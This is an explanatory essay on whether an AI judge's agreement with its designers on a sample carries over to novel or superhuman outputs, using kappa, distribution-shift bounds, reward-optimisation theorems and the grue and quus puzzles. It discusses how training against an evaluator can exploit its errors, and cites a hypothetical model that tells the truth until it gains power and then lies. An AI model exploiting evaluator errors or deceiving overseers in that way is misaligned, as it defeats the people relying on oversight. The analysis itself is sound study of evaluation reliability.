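# Does agreement between an evaluator and a designer on familiar outputs extend to novel and superhuman ones?

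## The question and the argument behind it

AI systems produce far more text, code and advice than the people responsible for them can read. Those people therefore leave most of the judging to a substitute, often another AI system, after checking on a sample that it judges as they would. Anyone who relies on the substitute has to make some assumption about how far this agreement extends to outputs unlike the sample, which is partly a statistical question and partly a philosophical one.

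A software company might use a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their bills. Staff read 300 ordinary answers and mark each one approve or reject. A language model with the company's guidelines in its prompt marks the same 300 and agrees with the staff on 276, or 92%. Satisfied, the company lets the model mark every answer from then on. Six months later, it replaces the chatbot with a much stronger one that drafts contract amendments, answers tax questions spanning several countries and proposes repairs to customers' own software. No one on the staff can confidently judge these answers. The same language model still marks them, and the company's dashboard still shows the 92% agreement measured on the billing answers.

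The imaginary company's procedure is a common one. An expert hand-labelled 320 responses for *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users contradict them. The researchers compared those labels with an AI model's and used the model to label the full set, which was too large for people to annotate.

There is also some reason to worry about the switch to a stronger chatbot. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained AI models to pick the correct one of two answers to a question. The training answers came from older models, which solved 17 to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems at the first attempt. The researchers then tried the judges on answers from newer models, which solved 42 to 50%. Every judge they trained on those problems did worse on the newer answers. (They measured accuracy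 against known solutions, which is a different thing from agreement with a designer, as will matter shortly.)

### Who judges, and by what

The *designer* is the person or body on whose behalf someone judges the outputs, and whose standards ought to count. In the example, the designer is the company, represented by its staff. The *evaluator* is whoever or whatever judges in the designer's place. It can be a hired human rater, an *AI judge* (a language model that gives verdicts on other models' outputs), or a *reward model* (which turns an output into a score that developers use as the training signal for another model). AI judges and reward models overlap because, as Singh and colleagues note, developers use automatic evaluators both to judge outputs and to provide a training signal. The difference in use matters because a model in training drifts toward whatever the evaluator scores highly,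 so the evaluator's scores partly determine which outputs it judges next.

A *verdict* is the judgement on one output: approve or reject, or which of two answers is better. A *standard* is whatever a judge uses to reach verdicts, written or unwritten. Two people can use the same word for different standards. *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers from Google's Chrome for Developers, describes two colleagues who disagree about what "playful" means. One takes it to mean creative language, the other bright colours. Both would approve a witty slogan in orange, but they would disagree about a witty slogan in grey. The guide recommends rewriting the instructions until the experts agree on which cases pass and which fail. This brings their verdicts together, at least on the cases they have looked at.

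In statistics, a *distribution* describes which things occur and how often. Singh and colleagues treat an AI judge's input as coming from two distributions, one of questions and one of responses, either of which can change without the other. At the imaginary company, both changed at once. *Familiar outputs* come from the same distribution as the sample on which somebody measured agreement. *Novel outputs* are those the sample did not represent, either because they are rare or because the sample had none of their kind. For delegation, an output is *superhuman* when neither the designer nor the evaluator can reliably judge its quality without help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight AI judges, recommends against accepting a judge as reliable without a statement of which slice of outputs it judged.

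### Measuring agreement

The *agreement rate* is the share of outputs on which designer and evaluator give the same verdict. Its well-known weakness is that it can be high even when the two have no standard in common. If two judges ignore the outputs and each independently approves 90% of them at random, both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time.

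Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes this luck out. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the usual definition:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge gives each verdict. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. For the two random judges, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.

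If the company's staff and the AI judge each approved 90% of the 300 answers, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so the 92% agreement on the dashboard gives a kappa of 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. Each would have rejected 30 answers, so their 24 disagreements would split evenly. The judge would therefore have rejected 18 of the 30 answers the staff rejected and approved the other 12.

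A lower agreement rate can go with a higher kappa. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, an AI judge matched human annotators on 86.7% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71. Chance alone would therefore have produced agreement only about 54% of the time, because neither verdict was as common as "approve" is at the company. The annotators matched one another on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76. Researchers commonly use agreement among humans as the standard for an AI judge, which is reasonable because nobody should expect a machine to agree with people more than people agree with one another. By the same standard, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) treats agreement within the range found among five experts as support for letting AI judges score a whole benchmark.

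Correlation is a poor substitute for either measure. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that always scores a little lower than people do. Its scores could correlate with theirs at 0.95 and still have a kappa of only 0.45, because it ranks answers as people do but gives them different marks.

Kappa corrects the agreement rate only for agreement by chance. Both figures come from the same sample, so a high kappa on billing questions doesn't establish that the evaluator and designer would agree on other kinds of questions.

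### The argument

Engineers are advised to check an AI judge less once it agrees well with people. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends that developers scale up once the judge is faster, cheaper and "consistently agrees with human annotations". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends calibrating the judge closely against human experts, after which occasional human review is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical procedure for deciding whether a judge can replace human labelers. At least three people label between 50 and 100 examples. The procedure leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the judge match the other people's labels. If the judge does better than at least half of the people, after an allowance for its lower cost, researchers may use it instead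 of human labelers.

None of this is careless. OpenAI also tells developers to make their test data resemble real traffic and to include edge cases, and Anthropic wants people to recalibrate periodically. For more outputs of the same kind, the step from a random sample to the rest is ordinary statistics. For outputs of another kind something else has to support it, and the natural candidate is the thought that the evaluator has got hold of whatever the designer goes by. Spelled out, the argument runs:

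1. Designer and evaluator agreed on familiar outputs.
2. They agreed because they apply the same standard.
3. That standard settles what to say of new outputs.
4. The evaluator can apply it to them.

Therefore the evaluator's verdicts on new outputs are the designer's own, and delegation brings in nothing foreign.

"Nothing foreign" means that every verdict derives from something the designer supplied. The evaluator can work faster and for longer than the designer, but it adds no values or tastes of its own.

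Only premise 1 can be observed directly in the sample. Premise 2 is one explanation of premise 1, and there may be others. Premise 3 is about the standard alone, so its truth doesn't depend on there being an evaluator. Premise 4 is about what the evaluator can do. An evaluator might be able to apply a standard and still fail to do so, so premise 2 has to mean that the evaluator keeps applying the standard after the test is over. With premise 2 read that way, the argument looks valid, and anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt at least one premise.

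An early relative of this argument appears in Yudkowsky (2007), *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. A man in a wheelchair has a device that brings about whatever outcome he specifies. His mother is trapped in a burning building, so he specifies that she should end up far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. His specification matched his wishes in every rescue he had pictured, but it also allowed this outcome, which he had not pictured. Yudkowsky concludes that "the only safe genie is a genie that shares all your judgment criteria", and that one could simply say to such a genie "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". (In a 2024 note he stresses that the essay is about how complex human values are, and does not claim that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand them.) The word "all" matters for delegation because a high agreement rate is evidence,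 at best, about the criteria that the sample happened to call on.

The conclusion also claims more than a designer needs in order to delegate sensibly. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, model a principal who can either choose for herself or let an agent choose. Suppose the two want exactly the same things. By a theorem that the paper takes from Dorst and colleagues, the principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision if and only if she *totally trusts* the agent's beliefs:

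$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is her expectation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the agent's. For any quantity X and any threshold t, if she learns that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must also expect X to be at least t. So shared values are not enough to justify handing over everything, because an evaluator with the designer's standard but bad information would still go wrong.

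For a narrow class of decisions, much weaker conditions are enough to justify delegation. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet on rain. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent will estimate it at either 60% or 40%, and she is certain that it will rain if the estimate is 60% and stay dry if it is 40%, so she considers the agent's estimates too cautious. She should let it handle any bet on rain, since she expects its choices to be at least as good on average as the ones she would have made alone. But suppose the agent estimates 60% and the bet costs 90 cents to win a dollar. Once she knew the estimate, she would accept the bet, while the agent would refuse it. Delegation is therefore justified even though their verdicts can differ. Similarly, a company might have good reason to keep its AI judge even if the four-premise argument fails, but it could no longer describe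 the judge's verdicts as its own.

Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent faces different problems than its principal would, because it has options she lacks. A good record on her problems may therefore come from the wrong distribution, like the 300 billing answers.

### What it would mean for agreement to survive

Suppose the company's AI judge approves a contract amendment that the new chatbot drafted. The claim that the judge and the company still agree could mean that the company would approve the amendment if asked today. It could instead mean that the company would approve it once its people had learned the relevant facts, followed the reasoning and had time to change their minds. Or it could mean that the shared verdict is also correct, so that the amendment does what it should.

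Verdicts before and after reflection can differ even on a modest task. Anthropic recounts how its model Opus 4.5 attempted a flight-booking problem in a benchmark that simulates customer service. The model's solution used a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, though by Anthropic's account it was a better solution for the user. The automatic check had delivered the verdict that the authors of the test laid down in advance, and people who looked at the solution thought otherwise. (An airline that wanted its policy kept might side with the check. Reflection by different people need not end in the same place, which is one reason to be clear about who the designer is.)

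A judge's rate of agreement with human experts can also be a poor guide to how often it is correct. When Norman and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, as a judge, it matched human experts on 84.1% of comparisons in a dataset of human preferences, excluding ties. In a dataset with objectively correct answers, it picked the right one 66.4% of the time. The datasets contain different items, so the gap can't be attributed solely to the difference between agreement and correctness.

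If all four premises hold, the evaluator gives the verdict that the designer's standard implies. This is closest to agreeing with the verdict the designer would reach after reflection. The designer's verdict today might differ because of haste or ignorance, and on a hard enough output the designer may not have one. Correctness follows only if the designer's standard is good.

### Which premise each new case threatens

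Some outputs are new only because they are rare or because they came from training that rewarded whatever the evaluator scored highly. They threaten premise 2 because two different standards can agree on every output in a sample and still disagree on outputs like these, as with the slogan in grey.

Unprecedented situations threaten premise 3. If customers start sending their own AI agents to haggle with the chatbot over bills, the company's guidelines may not settle how frank the chatbot should be with them, because the company wrote the guidelines before anyone there had considered the question. Philosophers of language use the term *open texture* for the way ordinary concepts leave unforeseen cases undecided. New technology threatens the same premise, and it can also threaten premise 2, because people who seemed to share a standard may extend it in different directions.

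Superhuman outputs cast doubt on premise 4. The chatbot's tax advice may well be right or wrong under existing law, but nobody at the company can tell which, and the AI judge may not be able to either. The problem is worse if the company and the judge have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of flaw that both miss, because their verdicts then keep matching and the agreement rate stays high even though the advice is wrong.

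The company's staff don't know what to say about either the haggling or the tax advice, so the two cases look alike to them. A competent tax lawyer could settle the tax question, but there may be nothing yet for an expert to know about the haggling. If the AI judge still gives a confident verdict on the haggling, something other than the company has made the decision.

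## What an agreement rate guarantees about new outputs

If we assume nothing about why an evaluator and a designer agree, only premise 1 of the four-premise argument remains, which is the agreement itself. Premise 1 alone still implies something about new outputs, and how much it implies depends on where those outputs come from.

### How closely AI judges match people

Premise 1 is often true. Han and colleagues ran 54 language models as judges of 1,994 answers that other models had given to questions about encyclopedia articles, technical documents and company files. Three expert annotators also marked each answer as right, partly right or wrong. The average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between two experts was 0.801. Half of the models came close to that level or exceeded it, and four of them agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with one another. In Calderon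 and colleagues' test of whether a model can replace human labelers, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets.

In the first study, both the models and the experts could see a correct reference answer, so their task was to compare a text with it. The imaginary company will want its judge to do more than that once the chatbot starts drafting contract amendments, because nobody has written reference answers for those.

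### The next output of the same kind

Suppose the company's staff and its judge had agreed on all 300 of the randomly chosen billing answers. They might still disagree on some answers that the sample missed. If they disagreed on 1% of all billing answers, the chance of a clean sample would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or slightly under 5%, and a higher rate of disagreement would make a clean sample rarer still. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. (A handy approximation for a clean sample of size n is 3/n.) The actual sample contained 24 disagreements. The same reasoning then gives an upper limit of about 11%, against the 8% that the staff observed.

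This guarantee requires only that the staff picked the 300 answers at random, that later answers come from the same distribution, and that the staff keep judging as they did. It does not depend on Premise 2. It would hold even for a judge that approved every answer under 120 words and rejected the rest, if that rule had matched the staff's verdicts on the sample.

The guarantee covers only the rate of disagreement, though, and that rate counts every disagreement equally. If the chatbot sends 100,000 answers a month, a 1% disagreement rate means 1,000 answers, and those could be the ones with the most money at stake.

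### When the mix of outputs changes

Now let the new outputs come from a different distribution. Call the old one P and the new one Q, and suppose that no output is more than W times as likely under Q as it was under P. Let d(x) be 1 if designer and evaluator disagree about output x, and 0 if they agree. Then the new rate of disagreement is

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,d(x) \;\le\; W \sum_x P(x)\,d(x)$$

and the sum on the right is the old rate. So the old bound gets W times larger. A 1% bound becomes 5% if W is 5, and it becomes worthless when W reaches 100.

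For example, say 2% of the company's billing answers were in Portuguese. After the company expands into Portugal, half are in Portuguese, but the answers are otherwise of the same sort. Portuguese answers are now 25 times as likely, so a 1% bound on disagreement becomes 25%. Disagreement would reach exactly 25% if the original rate was 1% and all the disagreements were in Portuguese. Staff and judge would then have disagreed on half of the Portuguese answers, which now make up half of the total.

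The company would struggle to work out W in practice, because the ratio has to hold for every feature of the answers that could affect a verdict, including features nobody has thought to record. The example assumes that only the language changed.

For an output that the old distribution never produced, P(x) is zero and no finite W works. The staff read no contract amendments, so the disagreement rate on amendments could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and 300 billing answers, or any larger number of them, can't narrow that range.

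There is another classical bound, which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give in this form:

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

The accuracy of a model f can't change by more than the distance between the old distribution D and the new one D′. One such distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of outputs. The same bound applies to an agreement rate. In the Portuguese case, the distance is 48 percentage points (50 minus 2), which gives a worse bound than W does. But if the company keeps its old mix for 99% of answers and the other 1% are contract amendments, W is infinite and the total variation distance is only one point, so disagreement over all the answers can't exceed 2%. A small share of novel outputs therefore has little effect on the overall rate,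 but the bound doesn't limit how often the evaluator and designer disagree on those outputs.

### Picking the outputs the evaluator likes best

So far, the outputs have changed for reasons unrelated to the evaluator, but developers often use the evaluator to choose outputs. In the simplest method, *best-of-n* selection, a model writes n drafts, the evaluator scores them, and the customer gets the highest-scoring one.

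Suppose that the evaluator overrates 1% of drafts, and that it overrates them so badly that it ranks them above everything else. The winner is then an overrated draft whenever there is at least one among the n. With 100 drafts, the probability is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

If an evaluator agrees with the designer on 99% of drafts taken at random, the chance that they disagree on at least one draft is just under 10% with 10 drafts and 95% with 300.

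The earlier bound applies here. A draft can win only if the model wrote it in one of its n attempts, so selection makes any draft at most n times as likely as before, and W is at most n. Mild selection therefore preserves some of the guarantee. A company that wanted the winner of 100 drafts to be overrated at most 1% of the time would need an evaluator that overrates at most about one draft in 10,000. To establish that by sampling alone, its staff would have to check about 30,000 drafts and find no disagreement.

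The 63% depends on the overrated drafts coming out on top. Suppose instead that they tie on full marks with another 10% of drafts, which deserve them, and the evaluator picks at random among the tied drafts. Then one winner in 11, or 9%, is overrated, whether there are 100 drafts or 10,000. And if the evaluator marked down 1% of good drafts and overrated none, those drafts would just not be selected. All of these cases are compatible with an agreement rate of 99%, because the rate measures how often the evaluator and designer disagree, but not which way they disagree or how high the disputed outputs rank.

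Training a model against an evaluator weakens the guarantee more than picking among drafts does. In *reinforcement learning*, the developer adjusts the model itself so that high-scoring outputs become more common. After enough training, the model may routinely produce outputs that the original would not have produced in a billion attempts, in which case no useful W exists.

### Low error and high regret

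Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a developer can safely train against an evaluator that does well on its test data. In their setting, a true reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation. One can think of it as the designer's standard written out as marks. The evaluator is a learned reward function, R̂, which developers fit to data from a distribution D. A *policy* is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions, and its *regret* measures how far it falls short of the best policy by the true marks:

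$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(\hat\pi) = \frac{\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - J_R(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)}$$

$J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy π, with later rewards counting for less. Regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

Let ε be the largest average error allowed for the evaluator, as a fraction of the range of the true marks, and let L be a limit on regret. A data distribution D is *safe* if, whenever an evaluator's average error on D is at most ε, every policy that is optimal by its marks has regret below L. If D isn't safe, an evaluator can have a low average error on D while the policy trained on its marks does badly, which Fluri and colleagues call *error-regret mismatch*.

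An evaluator can have a small average error and still lead a model to the worst possible regret. For example, a question might have three possible answers: a good one that the designer would give 10 marks, a mediocre one worth 5 and a harmful one worth 0. They make up 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the data. The evaluator matches the designer on the good and mediocre answers but gives the harmful one 11 marks. Its average error is 0.5% of 11 marks, or 0.055 marks, which is 0.55% of the ten-mark range. A model trained to get the highest marks from this evaluator will give the harmful answer every time, so its regret is 1, the maximum.

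The harmful answer can win only if the evaluator's errors on the good and harmful answers add up to at least 10 marks. An error on a rarer answer adds less to the average error, so the average is smallest when all 10 marks of error fall on the harmful answer. That average is 0.5% of the range, and below it the harmful answer can't win. If the harmful answer turned up once in a million answers instead, the limit would fall to one millionth of the range. To confirm by sampling that the disagreement rate was that low, staff would need about three million answers without a disagreement.

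The general theorems have the same shape. If D gives every possible action in every situation some positive probability, then some tolerance ε exists that makes it safe. Lukas Fluri, in a summary of the paper, gives a value that suffices:

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{range}\,J_R}{\mathrm{range}\,R} \cdot \min_{(s,a)} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The minimum is the probability of the rarest combination of situation s and action a, and it is the term that weakens the guarantee. A system that writes text has an enormous number of possible answers, so the rarest must have a tiny probability. The formula is also close to the best possible, since no one can improve on it by more than a factor of √2.

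Developers usually fix the error they can tolerate and then look for data, so the paper also takes the question in that order. D is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and D gives a total probability of less than ε to everything that policy ever does. The proof uses the same idea as the tiny example. An evaluator can be right everywhere else and give enormous marks to whatever the bad policy does, with little effect on its average error.

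Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. It could instead comply in many styles, such as using a cat emoji in place of every space, and the data will contain hardly any examples of that style. Adding more cat-emoji examples wouldn't solve the problem if there are enough other styles. With a tolerance of 1%, a hundred bad policies with no outputs in common are enough to make every distribution unsafe, because any distribution must give at least one policy's outputs a probability of 1% or less.

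Developers who train language models on human preferences usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Fluri et al. prove that, given data that cover every possibility and a small enough error, the trained policy will have lower regret than the original, provided the original left room for improvement. But even with the penalty, a data distribution is still unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the original model was sufficiently unlikely to give. Fluri et al. expect real language models to meet this condition, since these models put most of their probability on a small fraction of the possible answers.

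These theorems are worst-case results. One badly wrong evaluator is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that evaluator. Fluri acknowledges this, notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how far these failures explain the ones seen in practice. He calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are too immature for high-stakes use. The theorems also assume a policy that is optimal by the evaluator's marks, while real training normally stops well short of that. They therefore refute the claim that good agreement on a sample *guarantees* good results after optimisation, but experiments are needed to show what typically happens.

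### Where performance carried over

Quite a lot of experimental evidence suggests that performance on familiar data carries over to new data. Most of it comes from image classifiers, and the main results are several years old. Researchers measured the classifiers' accuracy against labels. If we treat those labels as the designer's verdicts, a classifier's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the designer.

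In 2021, Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models. They trained many models on one dataset, tested each on held-out images from that dataset and on images from elsewhere, and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line, a pattern researchers call *accuracy on the line*. (This is after a *probit* transformation, which stretches the ends of the scale so that the step from 98% to 99% counts for more than the step from 50% to 51%.) The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. R² was 0.995 across 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a later remake of its test set. It was 0.984 for models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018.

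Accuracy can still change when accuracy on the line holds. Models generally did worse on the new images, but one could predict the drop from their accuracy on the old ones. The classical bound can't give such a prediction, because it guarantees only that the two accuracies are close when the distributions are close.

The pattern also had exceptions from the start. In one dataset of tissue images from breast cancer patients, the new images came from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data and used different staining and imaging. Among models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. No one could have told from the familiar accuracy alone which models would do well at the new hospital.

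Checking whether accuracy is on the line requires correct labels for the new data, which a designer lacks when the new outputs are hard to judge. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to check without labels for neural networks. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer. Agreement between networks fell on a line when accuracy did, and not otherwise. When both did, the two lines had nearly the same slope and height. So one can measure agreement on the old and new data, check whether the points form a line, and, if they do, use that line to predict a network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data.

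The table gives some of the results. The last column is the average error, in percentage points, of the better of the two methods for predicting accuracy on the new data.

| New data | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remake of CIFAR-10 (10.1) | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 |
| Another remake (10.2) | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 |
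| Later satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| Wildlife photos, new cameras | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 |

The predictions in the bottom two rows are poor, but the user could have known that from the low R² for agreement, without any new labels. Baek and colleagues don't claim the phenomenon is universal. With other kinds of model, such as random forests, the line for agreement didn't match the line for accuracy.

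The method has since been extended to large pretrained models that developers adapt to a task with a little further training, which are closer to today's AI judges. Copies of one such model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the comparison unreliable. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that the lines reappear if the copies start their further training from different random values in the final layer, or if the user compares models with different pretraining. In principle, a company could use several judges of its own in a similar way to estimate how far their agreement with the staff falls on new kinds of answers. That would be an extrapolation, because these studies looked at classification and reading tasks with definite answers, and judging contract amendments is a rather different task.

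### Where it did not

The line could in principle slope the other way, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on new data. This can happen when models rely on a *spurious correlation*, a feature that goes with the right answer in the familiar data but not elsewhere. A wildlife classifier might learn to recognise bobcats partly by the daylight in its training photos. Relying on daylight makes it more accurate on familiar photos but less accurate on infrared photos taken at night. A judge of chatbot answers that relied partly on length would have the same problem if the longer answers in its sample happened to be the better ones.

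For some years, researchers rarely found inverse correlations between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, and one explanation was that spurious correlations matter little in real data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reported real cases, and the pattern depended on the size of the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features that a model can learn, can be enough to make the correlation negative.

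An average can also hide groups of new examples on which the models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Across 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system, models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on familiar data. On a subset of 55,000, about three-quarters of the X-rays, the correlation was −0.60. The models that were better on familiar data must have gained so much on the remaining quarter that their average still rose.

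A subset chosen because it shows an effect deserves some suspicion, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested their subsets on models that had played no part in the search. They report that random subsets kept the positive correlation. The hardest examples showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The subset with the reversed correlation made up half of a set of online comments, but only 6% of a set of drawings and other pictures. The version published at the NeurIPS conference says that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of averaging, which seems about right.

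The benchmarks may also have been too easy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks leave out harmful shifts in spurious correlations, so models that rely on those correlations still score well. If so, the line has held partly because of which new data researchers happened to collect.

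Spurious correlations also undermine the use of agreement as a warning. In the experiments of *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), agreement between models tracked accuracy almost perfectly when there was no spurious correlation and exceeded it when there was. Models that have learned the same shortcut make the same mistakes, so their agreement overstates their accuracy. A designer and an evaluator could share a blind spot of this kind. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares ways of predicting performance without labels, also finds that current methods fail when the groups in the data involve a strong spurious correlation. When the researchers instead split a dataset by category, which involves no such correlation, the failure went away. The agreement-based method's ranking of models then had a correlation of between 0.68 and 0.92 with their true order.

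### Why training against the evaluator is worse

Even with the exceptions, the record for natural shifts is much better than Fluri's theorems would suggest. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that helps explain the difference. In it, a classifier uses a flat boundary to separate two classes of points in a space with a large number of dimensions, d. The new data come from moving the centres of the classes in some direction. If that direction is random and unrelated to the classifier, accuracy on the new data is very nearly a function of accuracy on the old data. The deviation from this relationship shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

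The reason is that, in a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any direction fixed in advance, including the one in which the classifier is vulnerable. For example, a classifier in 100,000 dimensions might be right 97.7% of the time before the centre of each class moves by three times the standard deviation of the noise. If the direction of the move is random, their theorem implies that, with 95% probability, accuracy changes by less than 0.2 percentage points. If an adversary who knows the classifier picks the direction, a move of the same distance can reduce accuracy to 16%.

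Changes such as a photographer's new location or a hospital's new scanner happen independently of the classifier. But a developer who trains a model against an evaluator uses its scores at every step to push the model toward higher ones. Part of the resulting change is real improvement by the designer's standard, and part may exploit the evaluator's errors. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model aiming to deceive, because the scores alone provide the information that the adversary had. Miller and colleagues state explicitly that adversarial shifts don't follow the line.

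For the imaginary company, then, it matters where the new answers come from. If it bought the stronger chatbot from a supplier that had never used the company's judge, the shift in answers is at least independent of the judge's mistakes. Past experience with independent shifts gives some reason to hope that the agreement will hold, although contract amendments are very different from billing answers. If the company then trained the chatbot against its own judge for six months, that reason for hope would be gone, even though the average score from the judge would probably rise steadily.

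## When the same verdicts come from different standards

Any finite set of verdicts fits more than one standard, and two standards that fit equally well can give opposite verdicts on the next case. The judge's agreement with the staff therefore doesn't establish Premise 2, which is that they agreed because the judge has the company's standard. If the judge did have that standard, training a chatbot against it would do much less harm, because there would be few errors for the training to exploit.

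### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman gave this problem one of its best-known forms in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds and found every one of them green. They conclude that all emeralds are green, which seems a perfectly good inference. Now take a word that Goodman invented. By the definition in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a guide from the University of Notre Dame, something is *grue* if it is green and somebody has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. The thousand emeralds are all grue as well. If they support the conclusion that all emeralds are green, they ought to support the conclusion that all emeralds are grue, and in that case the next one out of the ground will be blue. (No emerald has to change colour for this. The unobserved ones would have been blue all along.)

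Nobody expects a blue emerald, but the two inferences have the same form and use the same emeralds as evidence, so something else must make one good and the other bad. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in predictions far more often.

Saul Kripke moved the problem from emeralds to rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the case as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents it, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*:

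$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x,y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic says they should answer 5 if they want to go on using the word as before.

Kripke calls this suggestion "absolutely wild" and asks which fact about the person makes it false. If the fact is that they learned a general instruction, such as to count out two heaps and then count them together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way as "plus". If it is that they were disposed to answer 125 all along, the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for numbers too long to read in a lifetime, which people have no disposition to add.

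People are also disposed to make mistakes. The encyclopedia describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that her answer is wrong by what she herself means by "+". If her dispositions determined what she means, she would be correctly computing some other function. Smith is a more realistic model of an AI judge than someone who computes quus. She agrees with everybody about 12 + 13 and 41 + 28, and she would get full marks on a test without any carrying.

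Kripke's sceptic draws a far stronger conclusion than a critic of premise 2 needs. She claims that no fact makes it true that the person meant plus, even if they have a perfect memory and complete access to their own mind. Kripke found this conclusion "insane and intolerable" and looked for a way to accept the argument. If the conclusion were true, there would also be no fact about what the company's staff meant by "helpful", and it would be hard to accuse the judge of meaning something else. The critic needs only the much weaker claim, which hardly anyone disputes, that the staff can't tell from 300 verdicts alone which of the many standards that fit them the judge is applying.

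### Does it follow that nobody can align an AI system?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks something much worse follows. His Scientific American essay *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025) compares two functions that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at a set future time, and then to lie. Both fit all the evidence researchers could collect before that time. Arvan argues that looking inside the model doesn't help, because it only yields more finite evidence that needs interpreting. He adds that for any well-behaved function, infinitely many badly behaved ones fit the same data, and he concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment.

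The last step doesn't work, because the number of possibilities isn't the same as their probability. Suppose we give a probability of one half to a model's always telling the truth. We divide the other half among infinitely many rivals that begin to lie on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on, with each rival half as probable as the one before. After N days of honesty, the probability that the model always tells the truth is

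$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^{-N}}$$

which is 99.9% after ten days. There are still infinitely many rivals left, but together they have a probability of about one in a thousand.

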